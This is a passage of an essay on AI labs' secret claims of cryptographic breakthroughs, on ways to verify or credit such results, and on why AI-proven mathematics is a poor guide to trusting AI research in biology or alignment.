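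*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) traces many of the early rumours to a misreading of a post by Scott Aaronson, who had predicted that AI companies were sitting on "bombshells". On December 6, *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarised an Axios report that sounded more alarming than the official statements. That report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), compares the NSA's checks on unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. The report and the official statements don't necessarily conflict, since an attack that needs more computing power isn't an immediate threat, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

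There was good reason for the secrecy, because a published method would help attackers before defenders had replaced their systems, and that could do far more harm than a few weeks of confusion. The companies' actions also support their claim. Both moved the replacement of their own cryptography forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do if they were bluffing. It seems reasonable to believe that the weaknesses are real, but there is much less evidence of how serious they are.

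Accepting a result on authority also leaves open who deserves credit. The companies can't cite the earlier research they used without hinting at the method, and an academic who finds the same weakness next year will have no public record to compare it with. The companies could publish an encrypted, dated account now and release the key once most systems are safe. For a complete attack, outsiders could supply test keys and ask the companies to break them, although this would reveal the algorithm. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a claim is true without revealing the details. Google tried this with a result in quantum computing, but Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the secrecy backfired.

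### A model for other fields, or an exception

The case for using mathematics as a model for other fields rests mostly on practices that don't require a proof checker. A biologist can say which stage of a study an AI model carried out, and a conference can demand a list of failed experiments. Automated research could even be better documented than human research. Wen and colleagues point out that people usually publish only what worked, whereas their agents record every failed attempt by default. Chen and colleagues' frozen papers and hidden tests show that alignment researchers can build partial substitutes for a separately written formal statement.

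The reliability of AI results in mathematics is a poor guide to other fields. Mathematicians could argue about credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof without doubting the theorem, but in biology or alignment research, readers have reason to doubt a result if the failed attempts aren't listed. A model's success with proofs is also weak evidence of good judgement on fuzzy tasks, where neither its developers nor its users can reliably tell it when it is wrong.

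The difference is greatest when nobody understands the work. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Terence Tao told an audience in Philadelphia in July that mathematics was "very, very close" to having a major result that was proved and verified but that no human could explain. Four months later the Riemann hypothesis came close to fitting that description, and mathematicians could still use the theorem safely. They couldn't safely rely on an alignment argument that nobody can follow, because people have to understand such an argument to know whether it is right.

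Other fields therefore have more to lose if their experts leave. The same article describes how William Thurston proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly and explained them so poorly that other mathematicians abandoned the subject. His theorems remained true without them, but if AI papers drove the specialists out of a branch of biology or alignment research, the field would lose the people who catch its mistakes.
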